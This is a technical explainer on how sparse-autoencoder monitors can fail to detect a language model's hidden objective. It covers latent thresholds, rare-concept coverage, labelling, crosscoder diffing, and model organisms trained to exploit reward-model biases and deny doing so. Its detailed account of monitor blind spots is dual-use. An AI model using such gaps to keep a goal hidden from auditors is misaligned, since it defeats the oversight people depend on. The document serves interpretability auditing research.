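# Can a sparse dictionary monitor miss a model's hidden objective?

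## How a sparse dictionary monitor works and where it can miss an objective

A sparse dictionary monitor checks a language model's internal state as well as its answers. While the model processes text, the monitor splits that state into many separately labelled parts, and when certain parts become active, it raises an alarm or flags them for an auditor to examine. The dictionary is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the monitored model's internal state.

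Much of the interest in sparse dictionary monitors comes from hidden objectives, which are goals that shape a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked. A model with such a goal may answer every question an auditor thinks of without revealing it, but the goal presumably leaves some trace in the computation behind the answers, and a monitor might detect that trace. The monitor might also miss it for several different reasons, and the auditor would see the same lack of a warning in each case.

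### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates the list, and the model converts the final version into a prediction of the next token. An activation is the list that the model holds at one layer for one token. An activation has fewer than 5,000 numbers in the open models that *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters.

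A single number in an activation often has no clear meaning by itself. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead used the feature as their unit, roughly a concept that the model itself represents, and assumed that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If an activation had only two numbers, it could be drawn as an arrow on a page. "This text is in French" would be one direction on that page, and the further the arrow reached in that direction, the more strongly the model would represent French. When several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. One argument for this view is that a layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can pick out a concept in a single step if that concept lies along a direction.

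A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a model seems to need far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues explain this with superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a slight activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that most concepts are absent from most tokens and overlapping ones seldom occur together.

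The smallest useful case has three features in two dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through it with the feature directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose one feature is present with strength t. Measuring the activation along each direction gives t for that feature and −t/2 for the other two, so setting the negative values to zero recovers all three feature strengths exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish it from an activation with no features present.

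The idea that features are directions remains an assumption. Engels and colleagues collect work that questions it, including evidence that two open models represent some concepts on a circle, and an argument that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that some features are directions and others are not. A dictionary of single directions still responds to a curved representation, but Shi and colleagues explain that it may cover the curve with many local detectors, none of which describes the whole, so an auditor who looked at one detector would see only a fragment.

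### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions but nobody knows which directions, one has to estimate them from the activations themselves. The SAE does this in two steps. An encoder turns an activation x, with n numbers, into a much longer list z, almost all of whose entries are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set out, with slightly different letters:

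```
encoder   z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
decoder   x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
loss      ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)
```

Each entry of z is the value of one latent, and a latent fires when its value is above zero. Each latent has a row in W_enc, which is the pattern the encoder matches against the activation, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction the decoder adds back in proportion to the latent's value. The b terms are constant offsets, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of x the decoder fails to rebuild. The second term is S, a penalty on using many latents, weighted by λ. L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

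A feature is part of the model and a latent is part of the dictionary, although much of the literature calls both "features". Whether a latent matches any of the model's features is an empirical question. The training loss rewards reconstructing activations from a few active latents, and it has no term for deception, goals or anything else an auditor might care about. Researchers hope that the description that needs the fewest active latents is also the one the model uses.

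Most SAEs enforce sparsity in one of three ways. The older method uses a ReLU for σ (negative numbers become zero and positive ones stay the same) and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) takes this method as its baseline. The L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it penalizes the size of a latent's value as well as its being active, so it pushes every value below the level that would best reconstruct the activation.

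Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and L0 is k. This is awkward for a monitor because whether a latent fires now depends on the other latents on the same token. A latent of moderate strength is set to zero whenever k others are stronger.

JumpReLU, the version that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, gives every latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty, called the L0 penalty, is based on the number of active latents, regardless of their size. This number changes in jumps, so it has no slope that training can use to adjust the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the activations close to a threshold to estimate how moving it would change the average loss.

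A made-up activation shows how the three versions work. It uses the same three directions at 120 degrees: d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d3 = (−0.5, −0.87). Here d1 stands for program code, d2 for "the grader will like this" and d3 for French. On some token, the model represents code with strength 4 and the grader with strength 3, so the activation is 4·d1 + 3·d2 = (2.5, 2.6). The dictionary contains exactly these three directions, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the offsets are zero. Before σ, the three latents are 2.5, 1.0 and −3.5.

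| Version of σ | Latent values (code, grader, French) | Rebuilt activation | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.5, 1.0, 0 | (2.0, 0.87) | 25% |
| TopK with k = 1 | 2.5, 0, 0 | (2.5, 0) | 52% |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1.5 | 2.5, 0, 0 | (2.5, 0) | 52% |

The grader feature is three-quarters as strong as the code feature, and the dictionary has a perfect direction for it. Yet its latent's activation is at most 1.0, because the code feature interferes with it, and is zero in two of the three versions. In those two, everything the model represented about the grader is in the reconstruction error, which the monitor does not check. Detection is harder in this example than in practice, because a trained encoder has its own weights and can undo some of the interference, and real dictionaries allow many more than one latent per token. But the example shows that a latent can fail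 to detect a feature even when the dictionary has the right direction for it.

### How latents get their labels

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered but not labeled. Since a dictionary may hold millions of them, people now mostly use other language models to label them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then showed a second language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. They estimated the cost at about $200 per million latents.

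The description becomes the latent's label. Paulo and colleagues test whether a language model, given only the label, can sort texts on which the latent fires from texts on which it does not. Including texts on which it does not fire helps expose labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" scored highly under an earlier scheme that put most of its weight on the firing examples.

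The choice of snippets also shapes the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be specific and fit those examples well, but fail to cover weaker ones. Using snippets from the whole range of strengths can produce labels so broad that they mean little. This matters for monitoring because a hidden objective may not appear at the strengths used to write the label. Paulo and colleagues also expected 32-token snippets to work badly for latents that track something over a longer stretch of text, which could easily include a goal that a model pursues over a whole conversation. Other latents are easier to explain by their effects on the model's output than by the text that activates them. For example, one latent they studied pushes the model towards words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

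Labelling latents from their top examples was still the main practice in August 2026, when Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) objected in *SAEVerbalizer* that such labels describe what the examples have in common, which may not be what the latent represents. Their method inserts a latent's decoder direction into a language model they trained to describe such directions, and it uses no example texts. This only partly solves the problem, because they trained the system on labels that came from top examples and scored it by its agreement with other labels made the same way.

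### From latents to an alarm or a list

Once the latents have labels, an operator can use them to build roughly two things. The first is an alarm. The operator picks latents whose labels sound relevant, such as "deception", computes a summary of their values over each transcript, such as the highest value on any token, and flags the transcript if the summary passes a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes this kind of monitoring, applied at scale to transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. According to *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the card, the pipeline found latents for concepts such as reward hacking and deception, flagged transcripts with values at the 99th percentile, grouped the flagged ones and filtered them for worrying behaviour. If the percentile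 is computed on the transcripts under review, it flags about the same share of them whether or not anything is wrong, so the method depends heavily on the filtering.

The second kind of monitor ranks the latents, and an auditor reads the top of the ranking, so nobody decides in advance which latents matter. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) summed each latent's value on the token that marks the assistant's turn, over a whole set of prompts, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave the list to an AI investigator instead of a person. It took the 50 strongest latents at every token of 50 general-purpose prompts, used a language model to judge whether the latents at each token shared a theme, and discarded the tokens where they did not. Any such filter can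 also discard the only latent related to the hidden objective.

Researchers in this field commonly compare dictionaries with linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. Training usually means collecting activations from texts with and without the concept and fitting a logistic regression, which gives a direction w and an offset b such that a high value of w·x + b for an activation x means the concept is "present". A probe needs no dictionary, but someone has to name the concept beforehand and supply examples, which an auditor facing an unknown objective cannot do. Shi and colleagues see a dictionary's distinctive use as proposing concepts that nobody thought to specify.

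A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k of the dictionary's latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) fit an ordinary probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and fit a new probe on those alone. If a probe with k = 1 does as well as a probe on the raw activation, one latent represents the concept. If the score keeps rising as k grows, the concept is spread across several latents. If no probe with a small k comes close to the raw-activation probe, the dictionary has either lost the concept or spread it across many latents.

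A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. Nor does a probe's failure prove that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rare, independent features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so the activation is the first feature minus the second. The best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance of each feature, however rare they are, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer.

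### What counts as finding a hidden objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a model with the kind of hidden objective an auditor might look for. They trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its answers contain needless decimal places or a film recommendation tacked on at the end, because documents in its training said that reward models give such features higher scores. Further training taught it to deny exploiting these biases.

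An auditor can name this model's objective or, more weakly, flag something suspicious. Naming the objective means stating that the model tries to please reward models by exploiting their biases. Flagging means only noticing a warning sign, such as an unexpected latent that fires whenever the odd decimals appear. Flagging can fall far short of naming. In that replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found a latent active during the planted behaviour but were unsure whether it would have led an auditing team to the goal. AuditBench, which plants behaviours such as secret loyalties, requires naming, but the scoring is fairly generous. The investigator submits ten predictions, and the run succeeds if any one of them captures the planted behaviour. An auditor in the field would have no answer key and would still have to work out which of the ten to believe.

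A monitor misses a hidden objective when the objective is active but the monitor doesn't flag it. It raises a false alarm when it flags an objective that doesn't exist. The miss rate is one minus recall, and precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. Lowering the alarm threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

A monitor's miss rate can be measured per token, per transcript or per model, and these rates may be very different. A latent that fails to activate on most of the relevant tokens can still reveal a model's hidden objective over a long enough transcript, provided it doesn't always fail in the same kind of context.

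### The chain of conditions for detection

For a dictionary monitor to find a hidden objective directly, five things have to hold.

1. The model represents the objective in the layer being read, on the texts being run. It might instead represent it at another layer, or only in situations the auditor never creates. It might also have no explicit representation of a goal at all, only a collection of habits that add up to one.
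2. The dictionary has a latent for the objective.
3. That latent fires when the model represents the objective.
4. The latent's label is right, or at least close enough to make a reader suspicious.
5. Someone notices. The latent is on the alarm's watch list or high enough in the ranking, and the person or program reading the output draws the right conclusion.

The probability of detection is the product of each condition's probability given that the earlier ones hold. With invented numbers, if each of the five conditions held 80% of the time given the earlier ones, all five would hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This calculation somewhat underestimates detection in general, because an auditor can also find an objective indirectly. The auditor may see a latent for a related concept, such as reward models, activating where it shouldn't, and work out the rest by ordinary investigation.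 This doesn't require a dedicated latent for the objective, but it depends more on the person or program reading the output, and it is more likely to flag the objective than to name it.

Several of the best-known failures of sparse dictionaries each violate a particular condition in the chain. Low magnitude violates the third condition because the latent exists, but the objective's feature is too weak on the token to pass the latent's threshold or rank among the k largest. Absorption violates the same condition in a more misleading way. A general latent such as "deception" doesn't fire on some cases where a more specific latent carries its direction, and the general one is probably the one on the watch list. Spreading violates the second condition because several latents each carry part of the objective, and none of them represents it alone, fires strongly or has a label that would prompt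 a closer look.

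## Whether the dictionary has a latent for the objective at all

Whoever trains a dictionary chooses which model to take activations from, at which layer and on what text, and how many latents the dictionary has. These choices largely determine which concepts get a latent of their own. Training a dictionary is expensive and several groups publish theirs, so an auditor often has to decide whether someone else's dictionary is good enough for the model they are auditing.

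### Why common concepts come first

The training loss is an average over tokens. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of tokens and adds a vector of length s to the activation on each of them. Ignoring interference, a latent that captured the feature perfectly would lower the average squared error by p·s². A feature with the same s that is ten times rarer would lower it by a tenth as much. Because the dictionary has a fixed number of latents, training in effect favors features with a larger p·s².

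Slightly refining how a dictionary represents a common concept can yield a larger gain than adding a first latent for a rare one. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 1,000 and already has a latent, and splitting that latent into two finer ones would recover another 1% of s². The gain is 0.001 × 0.01 × s² = 10⁻⁵ s². A first latent for an equally strong concept that appears on one token in ten million would gain 10⁻⁷ s², a hundred times less.

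In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it has a latent. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The model could list every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary they found latents for only about 60% of them. For 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), they then checked how often the word occurred in the training text and whether it had a latent. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65% of those in the largest dictionary did not,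 which left roughly 12 million.

This rule comes from one model and from words that are easy to count. A hidden objective is not a word, and it might be active over long stretches of a transcript, which would make it more common than any single name. Templeton and colleagues also note that a concept without a latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City, but an auditor would have to notice the combination.

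### A concept on one token in ten million

Research dictionaries are commonly trained on 500 million tokens, the amount *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference. A concept that occurs on one token in ten million would appear about 50 times in that much text. At 4,096 tokens per training step, it would appear in about one step in 2,400. Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary would need around ten million live latents to have an even chance of including one for that concept.

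| Live latents | Rarest concept with about an even chance of a latent | Occurrences in 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1 token in 16,000 | 31,000 |
| 128,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 500 |
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 42 |

Newer public dictionaries cover more models and layers, but they don't reach much further down this table. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. These have at most a million latents, and only four layers per model have dictionaries that large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models with 32,000 to 128,000 latents. Auditors are therefore much better equipped than in 2024 to look for an objective that is visible only at a certain depth, but not for one that is very rare.

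Training on more text doesn't make up for having too few latents. The million-latent dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope release were trained on 16 billion tokens, in which the example concept would occur 1,600 times, but they would need ten times as many latents to have one for it. They may also have been trained on too little text, since *The Geometric Wall* (2026) estimates that dictionaries of that width need about 60 billion tokens to converge.

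A standard remedy for dead latents makes it harder for a dictionary to keep a latent for a rare concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that counts a latent as dead after it has been inactive for 20 batches, about 164,000 tokens. An extra loss term then trains the dead latent to reconstruct what the active latents miss. A latent for the example concept would be inactive for that long almost all the time, so training would keep pulling it towards something else.

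The relevant frequency is how often the objective is active in the dictionary's training text, which may have little to do with how often it is active in use. An objective involving the model's grader might be active in every coding task and almost never while the model processes web pages. A dictionary trained on web pages would then have no latent for the objective at any realistic width. The auditor can raise the frequency by adding text in which the objective is active. If 1% of the training tokens came from transcripts in which the objective is active on one token in 1,000, its overall frequency would be at least one in 100,000, a hundred times that of the example concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* cites work by Bricken and colleagues, who added synthetic text about bioweapons and reported more latents on that subject. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised dictionaries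 for rare concepts in a chosen domain. Both approaches require a guess about the domain, and if the objective appears only after an unknown trigger, the auditor cannot know which text to oversample.

Reconstruction scores won't show that a latent is missing. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens and found that those trained on less data often reconstructed about as well as the largest run. Their latents differed much more. On Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents from the 5-million-token dictionary, and 29% from the 50-million-token one, had a close match in the 500-million-token dictionary.

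### The original model or the audited one

Most public dictionaries are trained on base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the dictionaries' training text is mostly web pages. Auditors usually examine a chat model, which has had further training. Either difference could leave the dictionary without a latent for the objective, but the difference in text seems to matter more.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this with refusal in the chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction", which the model is known to use. The paper tried to reconstruct this direction with two dictionaries, one trained on web text and the other on chats, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. More than 32 latents from the web dictionary were needed to reconstruct it better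 than a single latent from the chat dictionary. The best web latent seemed to respond to any mention of harm, while the best chat latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The usual scores showed only a modest gap, with the web dictionary explaining 75% of the variance on chat text and the chat dictionary 81%. A dictionary trained on the *base* model with chat text also did better than one trained on the chat model with web text. The experiment covers one small model with one dictionary per condition, and harmful requests are fairly common in chat logs, while examples of a hidden objective might not be.

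The change of model seems to do less damage. *SAEs usually transfer* found that base-model dictionaries worked about as well as chat-model ones on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, except on a few tokens with unusually large activations. They failed on the first Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also concludes that transfer depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned. Depth can matter too. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of a language model that generates text by diffusion, base-model dictionaries transferred at every layer tested except the deepest.

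In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models at three depths. They measured reconstruction error as a share of the activations' total variance, called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Moving the base dictionaries from web text to chat text raised FVU by about 5%, and moving them from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. In Gemma 2 2B, only 5 of the 64 latents that responded most to harmful prompts in the base model were also among the top 64 in the chat model.

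If an objective reuses the base model's features, a dictionary trained on the base model may well have the relevant latents, but their labels describe what made them fire in that model. FVU is an average, so it would barely change if fine-tuning had added one new feature on one token in ten million. Even for refusal, the 64 latents from the chat model only partly rebuilt the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Removing this partial direction from the model disabled refusal about as well as removing the true one, but a monitor would have had to track dozens of latents to get it.

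McDougall and colleagues continue training the base dictionaries on the chat model's own answers to users' prompts, which takes less compute than training new ones. Other releases still have a mismatch in either the model or the text. *Qwen-Scope* used the chat model for only one of its seven models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used chat models but trained on educational web text. An auditor therefore has to look up both the model and the text, because a dictionary trained on a chat model may not have been trained on chats.

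### Comparing the model before and after training

If training introduced the objective, the auditor can look for what training changed. This is called model diffing. One tool for it is the crosscoder, a dictionary that covers two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give both models the same text. A single encoder produces one list of latent values f from the two activations, and each latent j has a separate decoder direction d for each model:

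```
base model    ĥ_base = Σ f_j · d_j,base + b_base
chat model    ĥ_chat = Σ f_j · d_j,chat + b_chat
L1 penalty    Σ f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)
```

If a latent is useful only for the chat model, training should shrink the length of its base direction to zero. The auditor can then rank latents by how much longer their chat direction is than their base direction, and start with those that look most specific to the chat model.

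Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty makes a concept the base model already has look new in the chat model. In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty on the latent's base direction outweighs the small gain in reconstruction. That direction therefore shrinks to zero, leaving the concept in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the concept gets a chat-only latent while other latents reconstruct it for the base model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is exactly the same for a chat-only and a base-only latent that fire together as for one shared latent.

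Latent scaling tests for both artefacts. It finds the multiple of a latent's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model's. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near zero for a new latent and near one for a concept that both models have equally. Repeating the test separately on the reconstruction and the error shows which artefact caused a latent to be wrongly labelled chat-only. On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, and most failed the test. Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest latent values across a batch of tokens, largely fixed the problem, because two latents for the same concept take up two of the limited places when one shared latent would take up only one.

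These artefacts give an auditor false leads, but a crosscoder can also miss real changes. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from normal. Swapping in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activations removed 59% of the discrepancy over full responses. Swapping in the reconstruction error instead removed slightly more, so the dictionary missed at least as much of the chat behaviour as it captured. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations, and Galichin and colleagues think the second kind of change is typical.

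Narrow fine-tuning is harder still, because the change is small and rare and the crosscoder uses its few active latents for what the models share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserved 80% of the latents to explain it. They also trained on responses written by each model, which makes the changed behaviour more common in the data. They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk or flaw, such as a false belief or a secret word. Among the three most unequal latents, they found some whose directions strengthened or weakened the planted behaviour when added or subtracted. Fewer than about 20,000 latents were enough, and leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference.

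That is the best evidence here that an auditor can find a rare change without an enormous dictionary. But the method did only as well as an existing one that uses no dictionary. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves few other differences to search through, whereas a commercial chat model differs from its base model in many ways. Finally, the method needs an earlier version of the model without the objective, which an outside auditor may not have.

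### How much depends on the random seed

The random seed that sets a dictionary's initial weights affects which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. Only 30% of latents were shared on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, and 42% on Pythia 160M, with 32,768. On Pythia, after nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other. Some of these unshared latents had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, which is a problem because capturing rare concepts requires a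 wide dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues replied in 2026 with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, trained on GPT-2. Comparing only decoder directions, they found that about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and mattered much less for reconstruction. They also tended to lie in a subspace (a set of directions with fewer dimensions than the whole activation) that was similar across seeds, so the dictionaries covered roughly the same region but divided it up differently. About 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

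This is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but less so about a hidden objective, because we would also expect a latent for a rare concept to matter little for reconstruction. The unstable latents fired on about one token in 550 on average, so the result is weak evidence about concepts thousands of times rarer. An alarm on the whole subspace might survive retraining even if an alarm tied to one unstable latent does not.

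Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries by pooling the latents from several training seeds and keeping those that recurred most. An auditor looking for something rare would probably do better to keep all the latents. If each seed had an independent 30% chance of producing a latent for the objective, the chance that at least one of five seeds would produce one is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Extra seeds won't help if the objective is too rare in the training text for any of the dictionaries to learn it.

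### Checks before relying on a dictionary

1. **Compare rarity with size.** Look up the training text and the number of live latents, and estimate how often the suspected objective would be active in that text. If that is far below one divided by the number of live latents, a dedicated latent is unlikely. The sample used to count live latents has to be long enough: a perfect latent for a one-in-ten-million concept has about a 37% chance of never firing in 10 million tokens.
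2. **Measure FVU on the audited model's own transcripts.** A much higher value than on the dictionary's training text is a reason to retrain. A similar value doesn't show that any particular rare concept has a latent.
3. **Try stand-in concepts.** Pick several concepts that the model clearly represents and that are about as rare and abstract as the suspected objective. For each, compare a linear probe on the raw activations with a k-sparse probe at k = 1. Run the same test on an untrained dictionary of the same width, because *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found, with image models, that wider dictionaries match more concepts even before any training.
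4. **Train a second seed.** See whether the latents on the watch list come back. Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high-scoring labels, but few of their latents recurred across seeds, so this check can catch failures that good labels hide.

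## Signals too weak for the dictionary to record

Even when a dictionary has a latent for the right concept, that latent stays at zero on tokens where the model represents the concept too weakly. The training loss creates this cut-off, which can be derived in one line of algebra in the simplest case.

### Where the cut-off comes from

The loss of a JumpReLU dictionary is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ for each active latent. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with strength a along a unit vector, and the dictionary has a latent with the same direction.

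```
latent fires with value a     error 0     penalty λ     loss λ
latent stays at zero          error a²    penalty 0     loss a²
```

Firing lowers the loss only if a² is greater than λ, which means the feature's strength must exceed √λ. If λ is 64, the cut-off is 8. Recording a feature of strength 9 removes 81 units of error and adds a penalty of 64, while recording one of strength 7 removes only 49 units for the same penalty. Because the error is squared, weak features contribute disproportionately little to it. A feature a tenth as long as the whole activation accounts for just 1% of the activation's squared length.

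Real activations contain many features at once, which tends to raise the cut-off. Suppose another latent is already active, and its direction has cosine similarity c with the weak feature's direction. By changing its value slightly, that latent can account for a share c² of the weak feature's squared length without increasing the penalty. A separate latent is then worth having only if a²(1 − c²) exceeds λ. With c = 0.6, the minimum strength rises from 8 to 10.

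A trained dictionary follows this rule only roughly, because each latent has one threshold for all tokens and the encoder has to estimate *a* from a single weighted sum. An auditor can look up the actual thresholds in the dictionary's weights.

With the older L1 penalty, which is λ times the latent's value z, the loss for a single feature is (a − z)² + λz. The loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is below λ/2. This dictionary therefore also has a cut-off, and it lowers every value above the cut-off by λ/2.

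TopK has no λ, but its cut-off on each token is the k-th largest latent value. With k = 3, TopK drops a latent of strength 3 if the others have strengths 10, 6 and 4, but keeps it if they have strengths 10, 2 and 1. A TopK monitor is therefore most likely to miss a weak signal on tokens where the model represents many other things strongly. After training, BatchTopK normally applies a fixed threshold, so it behaves more like JumpReLU.

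Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of how much a weak signal matters to anyone trying to read it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) analyzes a simplified dictionary that can keep only a limited number of directions. Dropping a direction with variance s adds s to the reconstruction error. The harm to linear probes, averaged over all possible targets, is (s/(s + r))², where r is a penalty on large probe weights. With r = 0.1, dropping a direction with variance 100 adds 100 to the reconstruction error, and the harm to probes is 0.998. For a direction with variance 1, the figures are 1 and 0.83. Training therefore gives the weak direction a hundredth of the weight, although dropping it harms probes nearly as much.

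Deshpande also proves that two reconstructions can have equal error and equal L0 while preserving different readable signals. Adding a loss term for a chosen set of weak signals reduced the damage to them by 25% on synthetic data, without worsening reconstruction. But choosing the signals requires some idea of what the hidden objective is. A version of the term that protects all directions equally reduced the average damage by about 11% on GPT-2. On another model, Pythia, it gave no improvement for probes restricted to a few latents.

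### What the reconstruction error contains

Everything the dictionary fails to record ends up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Engels and colleagues studied this error in 329 published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations and fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. It explained less for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0.

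The linear error is the predictable part, and the nonlinear error is the rest. The linear error shrank as dictionaries got wider. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' total variance, provided the number of active latents per token (L0) stayed the same. At other layers, it fell somewhat with width. Raising L0 also reduced the nonlinear error. Wide and narrow dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

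To explain this pattern, Engels and colleagues propose three sources of error:

- Some features have no latent.
- Part of the activation may be dense, meaning that no small set of directions describes it.
- The dictionary makes mistakes when it estimates the features it does have.

When the dictionary has no latent for a feature, that feature adds error in proportion to its strength, and a linear map can often predict this error. The dictionary's own mistakes come from its nonlinear encoder, so a linear map mostly can't predict them. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linearly predictable error consists mostly of missing features and dense material, and the remaining, nonlinear error mostly of the dictionary's mistakes.

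They tested this by training separate dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The dictionary trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its labels were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are in the expected direction but fairly small. An auditor also can't dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless noise, because adding either part back to the reconstruction restored the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

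A weak signal could end up in either the linear or the nonlinear part of the dictionary's error. A feature that never reaches the cut-off behaves like a feature with no latent, so it should mostly be in the linear error. But if a latent fires only when its feature is strong enough, the error contains the feature's full strength below the cut-off and almost none of it above. A linear map can't reproduce that jump, so some of the signal would fall into the nonlinear error, which widening the dictionary does little to reduce.

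### How a good reconstruction score can hide a large error

Dictionaries are usually published with a figure for variance explained, which is one minus the FVU. This figure can be high even when a dictionary misses a great deal. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction unexplained.

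The dominant direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few positions of the activation on a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. They attract the model's attention mechanism to those tokens, and much of their size may have nothing to do with what the text says. Because they are so large, the single direction along which activations vary most, called the first principal component or PC1, can account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the content variance. If w₁ is PC1's share of the total, the FVU splits into two terms:

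```
FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content
```

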